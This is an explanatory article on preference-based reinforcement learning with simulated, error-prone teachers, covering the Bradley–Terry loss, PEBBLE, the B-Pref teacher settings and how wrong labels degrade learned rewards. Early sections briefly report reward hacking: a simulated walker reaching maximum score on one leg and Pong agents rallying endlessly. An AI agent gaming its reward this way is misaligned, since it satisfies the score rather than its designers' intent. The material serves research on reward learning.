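# Preference-based reinforcement learning with simulated teachers who make mistakes

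## How an agent learns a reward from comparisons

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. At each time step, the agent observes the state of its surroundings (for a robot, mainly the positions and speeds of its joints), takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Over many attempts, it adjusts its policy, the rule that turns states into actions, to collect as much reward as possible. Usually someone has to write the reward by hand as a formula that scores every moment of the agent's behaviour. Preference-based reinforcement learning (PbRL) replaces this formula with a learned reward. A teacher looks at pairs of short clips of the agent's behaviour and picks the better clip in each pair, a neural network learns a reward from these choices, and the agent trains on that reward.

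The teacher may be a person, a program or a vision-language model (an AI model that takes in images as well as text), and any of these can pick the wrong clip. Research on the effects of these errors mostly uses simulated robots and simulated teachers. Simulated teachers are programs that answer from a reward formula hidden from the agent and are programmed to make errors. In this literature, "noise" means wrong labels on the comparisons, not noisy sensor readings.

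### Why learn a reward at all

A reward formula needs measurements, which can be expensive to collect. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) lists equipment that earlier robotics projects had to install: accelerometers to detect that a door had opened, thermal cameras to detect pouring, and motion capture to track an object. A simple formula, such as 1 when the door is open and 0 otherwise, often gives the agent too little information to learn from. With a detailed formula, agents find ways to score highly that the designer never intended. Lee and colleagues trained a simulated two-legged walker on its benchmark's own reward, and it reached the maximum score while walking on one leg. With 200 comparisons from a human, they trained it to use both.

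An agent can also learn from demonstrations, but few people can demonstrate a movement for a body with many joints and a very nonhuman shape. Recognising the movement is easier. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, taught a simulated one-legged hopper to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. They asked for comparisons because people gave them much more consistently than numerical scores. On the robotics tasks, comparisons also worked better than scores as training data, even when a program supplied perfect scores, probably because the size of the reward varies so much from clip to clip that a network struggles to predict it.

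### The loop

Christiano and colleagues extended the method to deep neural networks, and most later work keeps their cycle. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for PbRL, gives a version with specific numbers. On its walking task, with a label budget of 1,000 (the total number of comparisons the teacher answers during training), the cycle runs as follows.

1. The agent acts in the simulator under its current policy, and the program stores every step.
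2. After each 20,000 steps the program draws 100 pairs of segments from the stored experience. A segment is a short clip of states and actions, here 50 time steps long.
3. The teacher answers each pair: one segment is better, or the two are equally good. It may also decline to compare them, and then the program discards the pair.
4. The program adds the answers to those from earlier sessions and fits the reward model, the neural network whose output will stand in for the true reward.
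5. The agent trains its policy on the reward model's output until the next session.

Ten such sessions use up the budget. Spreading the comparisons over training matters. When Christiano and colleagues collected them all at the start instead, the reward model captured only part of the true reward, and the agents that maximised it behaved strangely. In the video game Pong, for instance, some learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so they rallied endlessly. As the policy changes, it reaches states that no earlier clip contained, and the reward model's predictions there are guesses until the teacher has compared clips showing some of those states. The reward model in turn shapes what the agent practises, and so which clips the teacher sees next.

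### From an answer to a reward

The teacher's answer names a winner but no margin. To get from there to a reward for every single time step, PbRL relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical assumption from 1952 about paired comparisons. Write $\sigma^0$ and $\sigma^1$ for the two segments, $\hat r(s_t, a_t)$ for the reward model's output at one step, and $\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0$ for "the teacher prefers $\sigma^1$". The predicted chance of that answer is

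$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^0_t, a^0_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t)}.$$

The formula depends only on the difference between the two sums. If $\sigma^1$ has the larger sum by $d$, the formula reduces to the logistic function $1/(1+e^{-d})$, which gives 0.5 for a tie and approaches 1 as $d$ grows. Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo ratings used in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Adding the same constant to the reward at every step changes no prediction as long as the segments have equal length, so the learned reward has no natural zero.

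Fitting the reward model is then a matter of classification. The label $y$ is (0, 1) if the teacher prefers $\sigma^1$, (1, 0) if it prefers $\sigma^0$, and (0.5, 0.5) for a tie. Training adjusts the network to lower the cross-entropy loss, averaged over all the labels:

$$L = -\,y(0)\,\log P[\sigma^0 \succ \sigma^1] \;-\; y(1)\,\log P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0].$$

Suppose the walker strides forward in $\sigma^1$ and falls over in $\sigma^0$, and the teacher correctly labels the pair (0, 1). The reward model's outputs sum to 2 over the stride and 1 over the fall, so $d = 1$, the predicted chance of the teacher's answer is 0.73, and the loss is $-\ln 0.73 = 0.31$. Training raises the outputs along the stride and lowers them along the fall. Once $d$ reaches 3, the predicted chance is 0.95 and the loss is 0.05. The size of the loss gradient with respect to $d$ equals one minus the predicted chance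 of the label. It has shrunk from 0.27 to 0.05, so a label the model already fits has little further influence. By the same formula, a label that contradicts a confident prediction has a strong influence, whether or not the label is right.

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that teachers often make mistakes when two segments are similar in value, but almost never when one is far better. Christiano and colleagues thought that people sometimes press the wrong key even when the answer is obvious, so they assumed a 10% chance that the human answers uniformly at random. Half of those random answers would be right by luck, so about 5% of labels on the clearest pairs would be wrong. This assumption changes the predicted probability from $P$ to $0.9P + 0.05$, which can never exceed 0.95. A single contradictory label then adds at most $-\ln 0.05$, or about 3, to the loss, whereas without the adjustment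 it could add any amount. Later methods started from the unadjusted loss.

### PEBBLE, the common backbone

Most learners built to withstand wrong labels are modifications of PEBBLE, an algorithm from the 2021 paper of the same name. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), which presents one such modification, describes PEBBLE as the most widely adopted backbone in the field. PEBBLE keeps the loop above and changes what surrounds it.

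PEBBLE begins with a period of exploration before the teacher answers anything. An untrained policy moves at random, and clips of random twitching are hard to judge and teach little. For the first 10,000 steps or so the agent therefore pursues variety for its own sake. The quantity it tries to increase is the entropy of the states it visits, $\mathcal{H}(s) = -\mathbb{E}[\log p(s)]$, which is high when the visits spread widely and evenly. Nobody can compute $p(s)$ directly for a robot with dozens of state variables, so Lee and colleagues use distance as a stand-in:

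$$r^{\text{int}}(s_t) = \log \lVert s_t - s_t^k \rVert,$$

where $s_t^k$ is the $k$-th nearest neighbour of $s_t$ among the states visited so far. A state in a crowded region has close neighbours and earns little, while a state far from anything the agent has seen earns a lot. This is an intrinsic reward, meaning that it depends on the agent's own experience and on no task. The agent arrives at the first session with a range of movements for the teacher to compare.

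The policy learns by soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. SAC trains a critic network to estimate how much reward will follow from an action in a given state, and shifts the policy towards actions with high estimates, with a bonus for keeping the actions varied. It is off-policy, which means that it can learn from experience gathered under earlier versions of the policy and stored in a replay buffer, so it needs much less new experience. However, each stored step keeps the reward that the reward model assigned at the time, and these rewards become outdated as the reward model changes.

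PEBBLE relabels the whole replay buffer after every update of the reward model, so that all past steps carry current rewards. On Quadruped-walk, a task with a four-legged robot, Lee and colleagues found that relabelling improved performance markedly and that exploration before the first labels improved it further. But when the teacher's mistakes lead the reward model astray, relabelling applies the model's errors to all of the agent's past steps.

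The reward model is an ensemble of three networks, each with three layers of 256 units and different random starting weights. A tanh function at the output keeps the reward for any one step between −1 and 1. The sum over a 50-step segment can therefore range from −50 to 50, which is wide enough for the model to predict a preference with near certainty. Lee and colleagues plotted learned rewards against true rewards for the B-Pref tasks, using a teacher that made no errors. The two differed in scale but rose and fell together reasonably well.

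The three networks also help choose the questions. In disagreement sampling, the program draws a large batch of candidate pairs at random, has each network predict the chance that the teacher will prefer the first of the two, and asks the teacher about the pairs on which the predictions vary most. A pair with predictions of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 would be chosen before one with 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7. The evidence is mixed. Christiano and colleagues found that disagreement sampling hurt performance on some tasks, and Lee and colleagues saw no gain from it on the simpler locomotion tasks, though it beat random choice on the quadruped. PEBBLE's default was a related method, entropy sampling, which selects pairs whose predicted chance is near 0.5. The B-Pref comparison of learners and the RIME experiments both used disagreement sampling for every method they tested, so differences between those methods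 do not come from the choice of questions.

PrefPPO, the other learner in B-Pref, is the 2017 method of Christiano and colleagues with a newer algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO learns only from fresh experience, emptying its buffer after each round. PrefPPO handles a changing reward better but needs far more experience. On three locomotion tasks, it performed worse than PPO trained on the true reward, while PEBBLE with 1,400 labels matched SAC trained on the true reward.

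### The tasks and how they are scored

Nearly all the experiments use tasks from two simulated collections, and seven of these tasks recur. The DeepMind Control Suite provides the locomotion tasks, and papers such as *V-Simba* (2026) still treat it as a standard benchmark. Meta-World provides the manipulation tasks. According to *Meta-World+* (2025), it contains 50 tasks for a single model of robot arm, the Sawyer.

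| Task | Collection | What the robot should do | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | Control Suite | Walk upright on two legs, in a flat two-dimensional world | Episode return |
| Cheetah | Control Suite | Run forward as fast as possible, also in two dimensions | Episode return |
| Quadruped | Control Suite | Walk on four legs with twelve actuators | Episode return |
| Button Press | Meta-World | Press a button | Success rate |
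| Sweep Into | Meta-World | Sweep a ball into a hole | Success rate |
| Hammer | Meta-World | Hammer a screw into a wall | Success rate |
| Drawer Open | Meta-World | Pull a drawer open | Success rate |

Episode return is the sum of the true rewards over one attempt. In the Control Suite, the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1 and an episode lasts 1,000 steps, so the return cannot exceed 1,000 (*dm_control*, 2020). A perfect score is rarely attainable, but anything under 800 is certainly below the best possible. Cheetah has the simplest formula, which is forward speed in metres per second divided by ten, capped at 1. A cheetah running at a steady 6 metres per second would score 600.

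Returns are less informative for the robot arm. *Meta-World* (2019) argues that reward values do not directly show how successful a policy is, and defines a success test for each task, typically based on how far the object ends up from its goal. In the current version, described in *To Retain or to Adapt?* (2026), each episode lasts at most 500 steps and is recorded as a success or failure alongside the reward. The success rate is the percentage of episodes that succeed. It gives no partial credit, so an arm that brings the hammer almost to the screw scores the same as one that never moves.

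Manipulation also takes many more labels than locomotion. B-Pref allows 500 to 2,000 comparisons for locomotion and 10,000 to 20,000 for manipulation, where segments are 25 steps long instead of 50. Lee and colleagues allowed PEBBLE up to 50,000 on Sweep Into and Drawer Open. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took three to five seconds per comparison. At that pace, one person would need 42 to 69 hours to make 50,000 comparisons for a single training run. Researchers usually repeat each run five or ten times for every method and condition.

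Simulated teachers are practical because each of the seven tasks already has a true reward. The experimenters hide it from the agent, use it to answer the comparisons instantly, and use either it or the task's own success test to measure how well the agent has done. The simplest simulated teacher is the oracle teacher, which always prefers the segment with the higher true reward. SAC trained directly on the true reward serves as the practical upper bound for the scores of PEBBLE and the methods built on it.

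## B-Pref: six simulated teachers and how each one errs

To measure how wrong labels affect a learner, researchers need a teacher whose errors they can set in advance. Lee and colleagues provided one in B-Pref, presented at NeurIPS in 2021. They point out that earlier studies had simulated only teachers that never err. B-Pref's program, SimTeacher, has five adjustable parameters and six standard settings: Oracle, Stoc, Mistake, Skip, Equal and Myopic. Oracle always answers correctly, and each of the others has one fault.

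### Why a program answers instead of a person

Lee and colleagues accept that human feedback would be the ideal test, but it is too slow for a benchmark, whereas SimTeacher answers almost instantly. Testing one learner on one manipulation task, with six kinds of teacher, ten runs for each and 20,000 comparisons per run, would take 1.2 million answers. At the pace of Christiano and colleagues' contractors, one person would need between 1,000 and 1,700 hours to give that many.

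Using a simulated teacher also makes results comparable, because any laboratory can run SimTeacher with the same settings, whereas laboratories that hire different people will collect different kinds of error. Experimenters also know the simulated teacher's true reward, which they could never observe in a person, so they can tell which labels are wrong and by how much.

For locomotion, the benchmark's score is the normalised return, which is the average return of the agent trained on comparisons divided by that of an agent trained on the true reward. If the two agents reach 600 and 900, the score is 0.67. For manipulation, the score is the success rate. Lee and colleagues measure robustness by changing the teacher and seeing how far the score falls. They use Walker, Quadruped, Button Press and Sweep Into as tasks. The agent receives joint and object positions instead of camera images, which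 keeps problems with vision separate from problems caused by the teacher.

### The SimTeacher algorithm

SimTeacher receives two segments of $H$ steps each, along with the true reward $r$ at every step. It then makes four decisions in a fixed order.

1. **Skip the pair?** The program adds up the true reward of each segment. If even the larger sum is below the skip threshold $\delta_{\text{skip}}$, it returns no label and the learner discards the pair. This models a teacher who sees nothing worth rewarding in either clip.
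2. **Call it a tie?** If the two sums differ by less than the equal threshold $\delta_{\text{equal}}$, the program returns the label (0.5, 0.5).
3. **Which segment is better?** Otherwise the program draws a preference at random, with a probability that depends on the rationality constant $\beta$ and the discount factor $\gamma$.
4. **Press the wrong key?** With probability $\epsilon$, the program reverses the preference it has just drawn.

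The third decision uses the Bradley–Terry model, this time with the true reward in place of the learned one. The program first computes a weighted sum for each segment,

$$G^i = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r(s^i_t, a^i_t),$$

and then prefers $\sigma^0$ with probability

$$P[\sigma^0 \succ \sigma^1] = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (G^0 - G^1)}}.$$

The constant $\beta$ controls how reliably the teacher picks the segment with the larger $G$. At $\beta = 0$ the teacher is equally likely to pick either segment, and as $\beta$ grows towards infinity the probability that it picks the one with the larger $G$ approaches 1. The discount factor $\gamma$ controls how much earlier steps in the segment count. At $\gamma = 1$ all steps count equally. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the last step has weight 1, the step before it 0.9, the one before that 0.81, and so on.

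The order of the decisions matters when a teacher combines faults. The skip and tie tests use the plain sums, so $\gamma$ does not affect them, and $\epsilon$ can reverse a preference but not a tie.

### The six settings

| Teacher | $\beta$ | $\gamma$ | $\epsilon$ | $\delta_{\text{skip}}$ | $\delta_{\text{equal}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | ∞ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stoc | **1** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
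| Mistake | ∞ | 1 | **0.1** | 0 | 0 |
| Skip | ∞ | 1 | 0 | **adaptive** | 0 |
| Equal | ∞ | 1 | 0 | 0 | **adaptive** |
| Myopic | ∞ | **0.9** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With both thresholds at zero, the program never skips, because rewards on these tasks are not negative, and it never calls a tie, because a gap cannot be negative.

Later papers use $\epsilon$ for both the flip probability and the expected error rate, which is the share of labels that contradict the true reward. This can mislead, because the two are equal for Mistake but not for Stoc and Myopic, which produce wrong labels even though their flip probability is 0. On clear pairs, Mistake gets about 10% of labels wrong, twice the 5% that Christiano and colleagues allowed for.

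The paper's appendix has a misprint that lists Mistake with $\epsilon = 0$, which would make it identical to Oracle. The value is 0.1 in both the main text and the code that Lee and colleagues released. The code uses −1 to represent an infinite $\beta$, and its instructions use the name "Noisy teacher" for Stoc.

### A threshold that moves with the agent

Skip needs a threshold for "too little reward" and Equal needs one for "too close to call", and no fixed number works across tasks. *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) gives the reward formulas for several benchmark tasks. Walker gives at most 1 per step, while Button Press gives at most 10, with up to 2 for reaching the button and up to 8 for pressing it. A perfect clip is therefore worth 50 on Walker (50 steps) and 250 on Button Press (25 steps). A threshold of 3 would be 6% of a perfect clip's reward on Walker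 and about 1% on Button Press.

A fixed number also fails within a single task, because the agent improves. Early in training, a walker with an average return of 50 earns only 2.5 in a typical 50-step clip. With a threshold of 3, Skip would refuse most pairs and Equal would call nearly everything a tie, just when the reward model has the most to learn. Lee and colleagues therefore tie the threshold to the agent's current performance:

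$$\delta = \frac{H}{T} \times R_{\text{avg}} \times 0.1.$$

Here $T$ is the length of an episode and $R_{\text{avg}}$ is the average return of the current policy. Dividing $R_{\text{avg}}$ by $T$ gives the average reward per step, and multiplying by $H$ gives the total reward of an average clip. The threshold is a tenth of that total. It is 0.25 for the beginner with a return of 50, and rises to 3 once the same walker's return reaches 600.

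Skip compares this number with the larger of the two sums, so it refuses a pair only when both clips earn less than a tenth of the current average. Equal compares it with the gap between the sums. If two clips have high, nearly equal sums, Skip picks one and Equal calls a tie.

The paper's discussion of results blurs this distinction by describing Skip as a teacher that skips pairs with similar behaviours. Such a teacher would withhold the hardest comparisons, whereas Skip, as the algorithm defines it, withholds comparisons between two failures. Later work has followed the algorithm. Cheng and colleagues restate the rule using the larger sum, and Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, describe skipping as a response to low-quality clips.

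### One pair, six teachers

In this example, two segments are each four steps long. Segment A starts well and ends badly, with rewards of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, totaling 2.0. Segment B starts badly and ends fairly well, with rewards of 0.2, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.7, totaling 1.8. A is slightly better by the true reward. If the episode lasts 1,000 steps and the agent's average return is 600, the adaptive threshold is 4/1,000 × 600 × 0.1 = 0.24.

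| Teacher | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 2.0 is more than 1.8 | A |
| Stoc | $1/(1+e^{-0.2}) = 0.55$ | A 55% of the time, B 45% |
| Mistake | The correct answer, reversed with probability 0.1 | A 90% of the time, B 10% |
| Skip | The larger sum, 2.0, is above 0.24 | A |
| Equal | The gap, 0.2, is below 0.24 | Tie |
| Myopic | 1.58 for A is less than 1.64 for B | B |

The Myopic teacher's figures come from weighting the four steps by 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. Segment A's reward came in the steps with the lowest weights, so the weighting reverses the ranking of the segments.

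The weighting is mild over four steps but severe over the 50 steps of a locomotion clip. The 50 weights add up to 9.95, and the last ten add up to 6.51, so the final fifth of the clip carries about two thirds of the total weight. The first half carries 7%. Myopic still often agrees with Oracle. If the quality of each robot's behaviour stays constant throughout its clip, the weighting shrinks both sums in the same proportion and doesn't change which is larger. The two teachers can disagree only when the quality changes during a clip, as when a walker strides well and then stumbles.

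Stoc also behaves differently on long clips, because its error rate depends on how much the two clips' summed rewards differ. It is wrong 45% of the time when the sums differ by 0.2, 27% at a difference of 1, 5% at 3, and less than 1% at 5. If one walker earns 0.9 per step and another earns 0.5, the sums for their 50-step clips differ by 20. Stoc would then pick the worse clip about twice in a billion tries, while Mistake would pick it one time in ten.

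Stoc's errors depend on the size of the gap, so they also depend on the scale of the task's reward. Lee and colleagues adjusted the thresholds for scale but set $\beta$ to 1 on every task, so Stoc is more careless on some tasks than on others. On Walker, a gap worth 1% of a perfect clip is 0.5, and Stoc gets it wrong 38% of the time. On Button Press, the same 1% is 2.5, and the error rate falls to 8%.

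### What kind of fault each teacher has

*B-Pref* tests all five faulty teachers side by side, although they affect the data in different ways. Only Stoc, Mistake and Myopic give wrong answers. To compare the teachers, we can use a definition from *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which describes a teacher by a function $N(\sigma^0, \sigma^1)$, the probability that the teacher reverses the correct label on that pair.

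For Mistake, $N$ is 0.1 on every pair. This noise is uniform, so an easy comparison is as likely to go wrong as a hard one. For Stoc, $N = 1/(1+e^{|d|})$, where $d$ is the difference between the true sums, so errors are still random but more likely on close pairs. For Myopic, $N$ is either 0 or 1. Myopic always gives the same answer to the same pair, so its errors are a consistent bias rather than noise in the everyday sense. Stoc and Myopic both count as feature-dependent noise because $N$ varies from pair to pair. Later researchers have extended this category to errors based on what the teacher can see.

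Skip and Equal never contradict the true reward. Skip withholds data, and Equal replaces a correct but narrow preference with a soft label, which trains the reward model to predict equal reward sums for the two segments.

A fix that works for one of these errors can be useless for another. The simplest fix is to ask the same question three times and take the majority answer. This raises the share of correct labels from 90% to 97% for Mistake, but only from 55% to 57% for Stoc on the pair above. It changes nothing for Myopic, which chooses B all three times.

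Filtering has similar limits. Small-loss selection treats the labels that the reward model already fits well as correct, so it depends on wrong labels having clearly higher losses. If the model gives the better clip a 95% chance of winning, a correct label has a loss of 0.05 and a reversed one a loss of 3.0, so the reversed label is easy to spot. Mistake regularly produces reversed labels of this kind because it errs on clear pairs as often as on close ones. Stoc errs mostly on pairs where even a perfect reward model would give both clips similar chances of winning. On the example pair, such a model would give the correct label a loss of 0.60 and the wrong one a loss of 0.80, which makes them hard to tell apart by loss.

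Stoc's errors may be better left uncorrected. At $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 1$, Stoc is exactly the teacher that the reward model's loss function assumes. The frequency of its errors also carries information that Oracle never gives. For example, if A beats B in 55% of many trials, the gap between them must be about 0.2. A filter that removed every wrong label would remove this information too. Each error is also small, because it confuses two clips of nearly the same value. With enough labels, a learner should in theory cope better with Stoc than with Mistake, but label budgets are limited in practice, and the learners in *B-Pref* often did poorly with both.

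Myopic needs a different correction. If the experimenters knew its discount factor, they could put the same weights into the reward model's sums, and the labels would then correctly show which clip has the higher weighted reward. PEBBLE's reward model uses unweighted sums and scores each step without information about its position in the clip, so it cannot learn the weighting. But the program cuts clips from all over the agent's experience, so a given posture appears early in some clips and late in others, and part of the bias should average out. Lee and colleagues do not give the learner the type or strength of its teacher's fault, but they suggest that estimating the fault could make learning more efficient.

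Skip leaves nothing to filter, but it yields fewer labels. A bad clip still gets a label whenever the program pairs it with a better one, but failures are not ranked against each other, and a beginner's experience may consist mostly of failures. Equal makes filtering harder because the loss on a tie can never fall below 0.69, even when the model predicts exactly 50%, whereas the loss on a well-fitted preference approaches 0. A rule that discards labels by the size of their loss would throw out valid ties unless it made an allowance for them.

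### One fault at a time

Each faulty teacher differs from Oracle in one parameter, so any change in the agent's score can be attributed to that parameter. Lee and colleagues note that users of the benchmark could easily combine several faults in one teacher. They do not claim that any of the five faulty teachers matches a real person, and learning how people err would require studies with human teachers.

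Combined faults can interact, however. A teacher with $\beta = 1$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$ would choose A over B 49% of the time, which is close to chance. On long clips, the discount factor also makes a Stoc-like teacher err more often. Suppose one walker earns 0.05 more than another at every step. Over 50 steps the plain sums differ by 2.5, and Stoc errs 8% of the time. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the weighted sums differ by only 0.5 and the error rate rises to 38%, even though the weighting favours neither clip. This does not happen in the standard Myopic setting, because $\beta$ is infinite and any difference, however small, decides the answer.

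Kim and colleagues mixed the faults differently. They adapted all five to judgements against a fixed standard, because their simulated users label single clips as good or bad. For each label from a noisy user, the program picks one fault at random and applies only that one, so the same user may be short-sighted about one clip and press the wrong key on the next. The milder of the two noise levels keeps B-Pref's values of 1 for $\beta$, 0.9 for $\gamma$ and 0.1 for $\epsilon$, and the harsher one uses 0.5, 0.85 and 0.2. Kim and colleagues also rescaled the myopic weights to add up to 1. Skipping no longer depends on the clip's quality, because the program randomly drops 10% or 25% of the labels it selects for this fault.

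## What wrong labels did to five learning methods

Lee and colleagues ran PEBBLE and PrefPPO with all six SimTeacher settings, and both learners often did badly when the teacher gave wrong labels. Three later methods, SURF, RUNE and MRN, extend PEBBLE so that it needs fewer labels. With a teacher that flips labels at random, all three scored below plain PEBBLE.

### PEBBLE and PrefPPO with the six teachers

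The experiment covered B-Pref's four tasks, with ten runs for each combination of learner, teacher and task. Lee and colleagues tuned the learners' settings separately for each task. PrefPPO had the same exploration phase as PEBBLE, as did the SAC and PPO agents that trained on the true reward.

Each score is an interquartile mean, the average of the runs left after dropping the lowest and highest quarters of the results. With ten runs, that leaves the middle five or six. A single unusually good or bad run therefore has little effect on the score, which is useful in a field where results vary a lot between runs. But complete failures in two of ten runs would not count against a learner, which is a drawback in a study of robustness.

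PEBBLE beat PrefPPO on most tasks, with the largest gains on the robot arm. Both learners did fairly well with Oracle, Equal and Skip, the three teachers that never contradict the true reward, but often did badly with Mistake and Stoc. Lee and colleagues put Myopic in neither group.

The poor results with Stoc are surprising, because Stoc almost never errs when one long clip is clearly better than the other. Disagreement sampling, which both learners used, probably explains part of this. In a separate test on Quadruped, Lee and colleagues gave PEBBLE 2,000 labels from the Equal teacher and counted the ties. Disagreement and entropy sampling produced more ties than the other ways of choosing pairs, which means they favour pairs with similar rewards. Stoc errs most on those pairs, so its error rate during training should be higher than on pairs drawn at random.

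### When a tie or a skipped pair beats a correct label

On Quadruped, both learners scored higher with Equal and Skip than with Oracle. Cheng and colleagues later saw the same pattern with PEBBLE, which reached a return of 620 with Oracle, 743 with Equal and 776 with Skip.

The loss function may explain Equal's result. Oracle picks a winner even when the two sums differ by only 0.01, and its label is the same as it would be for a difference of 40. The cross-entropy loss on such a label keeps falling as the predicted gap grows, so training pushes the predictions for two nearly equal clips apart. The loss on a tie label is lowest when the predicted gap is zero. If the reward model gives one of two nearly equal clips a 90% chance of being preferred, a tie label pulls that prediction back towards 50%, while Oracle's label may push it further away. Tie labels therefore give the model some information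 about the size of differences, which Oracle's labels never do. This matters more with disagreement sampling because it selects so many close pairs. In the Quadruped test, the sampling methods that drew the most ties also led to the highest returns, although Lee and colleagues attribute this to the uncertain pairs being more informative.

Skip does not compare two failures. Oracle ranks them, so the reward model has to learn which of two falls was slightly less bad. An agent that can already walk gains little from knowing that. This explanation is plausible, but neither group of researchers isolated it in an experiment.

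The advantage may be partly due to chance. Cheng and colleagues' averages come from five runs each, and the returns with Oracle had a standard deviation of 194. When they ran MRN with the same teachers, the average return on Quadruped was slightly higher with Oracle (683) than with Equal (667) or Skip (653). On Hammer, MRN succeeded 67% of the time with Oracle, 44% with Equal and 52% with Skip, whereas PEBBLE had done better with Equal and Skip than with Oracle on that task too.

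### How far PEBBLE falls

Lee and colleagues published their results as charts, so the clearest numbers come from Cheng and colleagues, who ran PEBBLE with the Mistake teacher at several error rates. When the error rate ε rose from 0.1 to 0.3, the return on Walker fell from 749 to 431 and the success rate on Button Press fell from 93% to 22%.

These two comparisons understate the damage, because the label budget was larger at the higher error rate. Below ε = 0.2, the learners received 500 labels on Walker and 10,000 on Button Press. From ε = 0.2 upwards, they received 1,000 and 20,000. Cheng and colleagues also varied the error rate and the budget separately:

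| Task and basic budget | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.2, double budget | ε = 0.3, double budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, 500 labels | 749 | 490 | 230 | 656 | 431 |
| Quadruped, 2,000 labels | 292 | 171 | 125 | 212 | 165 |
| Button Press, 10,000 labels | 93% | 22% | 18% | 26% | 22% |

With Oracle, PEBBLE scored 877 on Walker, 620 on Quadruped and 100% on Button Press. Its return on Walker fell steadily as the error rate rose, while on Quadruped it lost more than half its return at an error rate of only 10%. Its success rate on Button Press barely fell at an error rate of 10% but collapsed at 20%, though the all-or-nothing success test probably makes that drop look steeper. On Hammer, PEBBLE succeeded only 37% of the time even with Oracle. A 10% error rate made no visible difference there, but at 30%, with the same 20,000 labels, its success rate was 16%.

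### How a wrong label does its damage

Each label changes the reward model through its loss gradient, whose size is one minus the probability the model gave that label. If the model correctly gives the better clip a 95% chance of being preferred, a correct label produces a gradient of size 0.05 and a wrong label produces one of size 0.95, which is 19 times as large.

Correct labels can offset the pull of a wrong label only by outnumbering it. Suppose ten pairs of clips are so alike that the model makes the same prediction for all of them, and nine are labeled correctly and one wrongly. At a prediction of 0.95, each correct label pulls upward with a force of 0.05, for a total of 0.45, while the wrong label pulls downward with 0.95. The prediction falls until the two sides balance at 0.9, where the model still ranks the clips correctly but with less confidence.

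Label smoothing is a standard remedy for overconfidence. Lee and colleagues tried it on Walker with the Mistake teacher and 500 labels, and the gains were marginal. They replaced each label $y$ with $0.9y + 0.05$, so that (0, 1) became (0.05, 0.95). Cheng and colleagues used the same formula at ε = 0.3 and found no consistent benefit. With smoothing, PEBBLE's return fell from 431 to 425 on Walker and from 125 to 117 on Quadruped, while its success rate rose from 22% to 28% on Button Press and fell from 9% to 4% on Hammer.

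The gradient explains why smoothing does so little. When the model predicts 0.95, a smoothed wrong label still produces a gradient of 0.90, while a smoothed correct label produces none. Lee and colleagues describe their formula as following Christiano and colleagues, but the 2017 method adjusts the model's prediction, not the label. That adjustment would cut the wrong label's gradient to about 0.45, and the gradient would shrink towards zero as the model grew more confident. Neither Lee and colleagues nor Cheng and colleagues report testing that version.

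The balance of nine labels against one also depends on similar pairs coming up many times, but in practice the budget is small and the network is large. The connections between the three layers of one reward network alone have more than 130,000 adjustable weights. A budget of 500 labels at ε = 0.1 contains about 50 wrong ones, and 1,000 labels at ε = 0.3 contain about 300. A network of this size can memorise the wrong labels by fitting each one individually. Cheng and colleagues note from earlier work on image recognition and other classification tasks that networks tend to learn general patterns first and memorise exceptions later. The reward model has time to do both because it trains on the same labels again after every session.

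The network can memorise a wrong label with only a small change in reward per step. To raise the predicted chance of the wrong answer from 5% to 95%, the gap between the two clips' summed rewards has to shift by about 5.9. If that shift is split evenly between two 50-step clips, each step's reward changes by about 0.06, on a scale from −1 to 1. The predicted rewards become slightly too high for states in the worse clip and slightly too low for those in the better clip. Because the network generalises, the rewards for similar states shift as well.

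From there, the error passes into SAC's critic, which adds up future rewards and multiplies each by a discount factor that shrinks with its distance in time. Writers also call this factor $\gamma$, but it belongs to the agent and has nothing to do with the Myopic teacher. Cheng and colleagues prove a limit on the resulting error. If the learned reward differs from the true reward by $\delta$ on average over the states and actions that a policy visits, the value estimates for that policy differ on average by at most

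$$\delta + \gamma\delta + \gamma^2\delta + \dots = \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

The experiments used $\gamma = 0.99$, so an error in the reward can cause an error up to 100 times as large in the value.

The factor of 100 is less alarming than it sounds, because it applies to the rewards as well as the errors. A reward of 1 at every step adds up to a value of 100. The limit also assumes the worst case, in which the errors at all steps have the same sign. If the reward were too high by exactly $\delta$ everywhere, every value would rise by the same amount and the agent would choose the same actions. If the errors were independent from step to step, they would largely cancel, typically adding up to about $7\delta$.

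Wrong labels do harm in the case between these two, when they inflate the reward for one way of moving and not for another. An agent that keeps moving that way collects the same error at every step. If a single memorised label shifts the reward by 0.06, the value of continuing to move that way could rise by up to 6, as much as six steps at the highest reward the model can give. Training favours actions with high values, so the agent is more likely to adopt this behaviour than to avoid it, and the next clips then show it. New comparisons may expose the mistake, since the teacher usually answers correctly, but correcting it uses part of the budget.

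### How many labels would make up for the errors

Uniform noise does not destroy the information in the labels as long as the error rate stays below 50%. Suppose the model could see unlimited labels for one pair. A share $1-\varepsilon$ of them would favour the better clip, and the cross-entropy loss is lowest when the predicted chance equals that share. The best-fitting gap is therefore

$$d^* = \ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

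The gap is 2.20 at ε = 0.1, 0.85 at ε = 0.3 and 0 at ε = 0.5. It shrinks as errors become more common, but it keeps the correct sign at error rates below 50%, so the model keeps the correct order.

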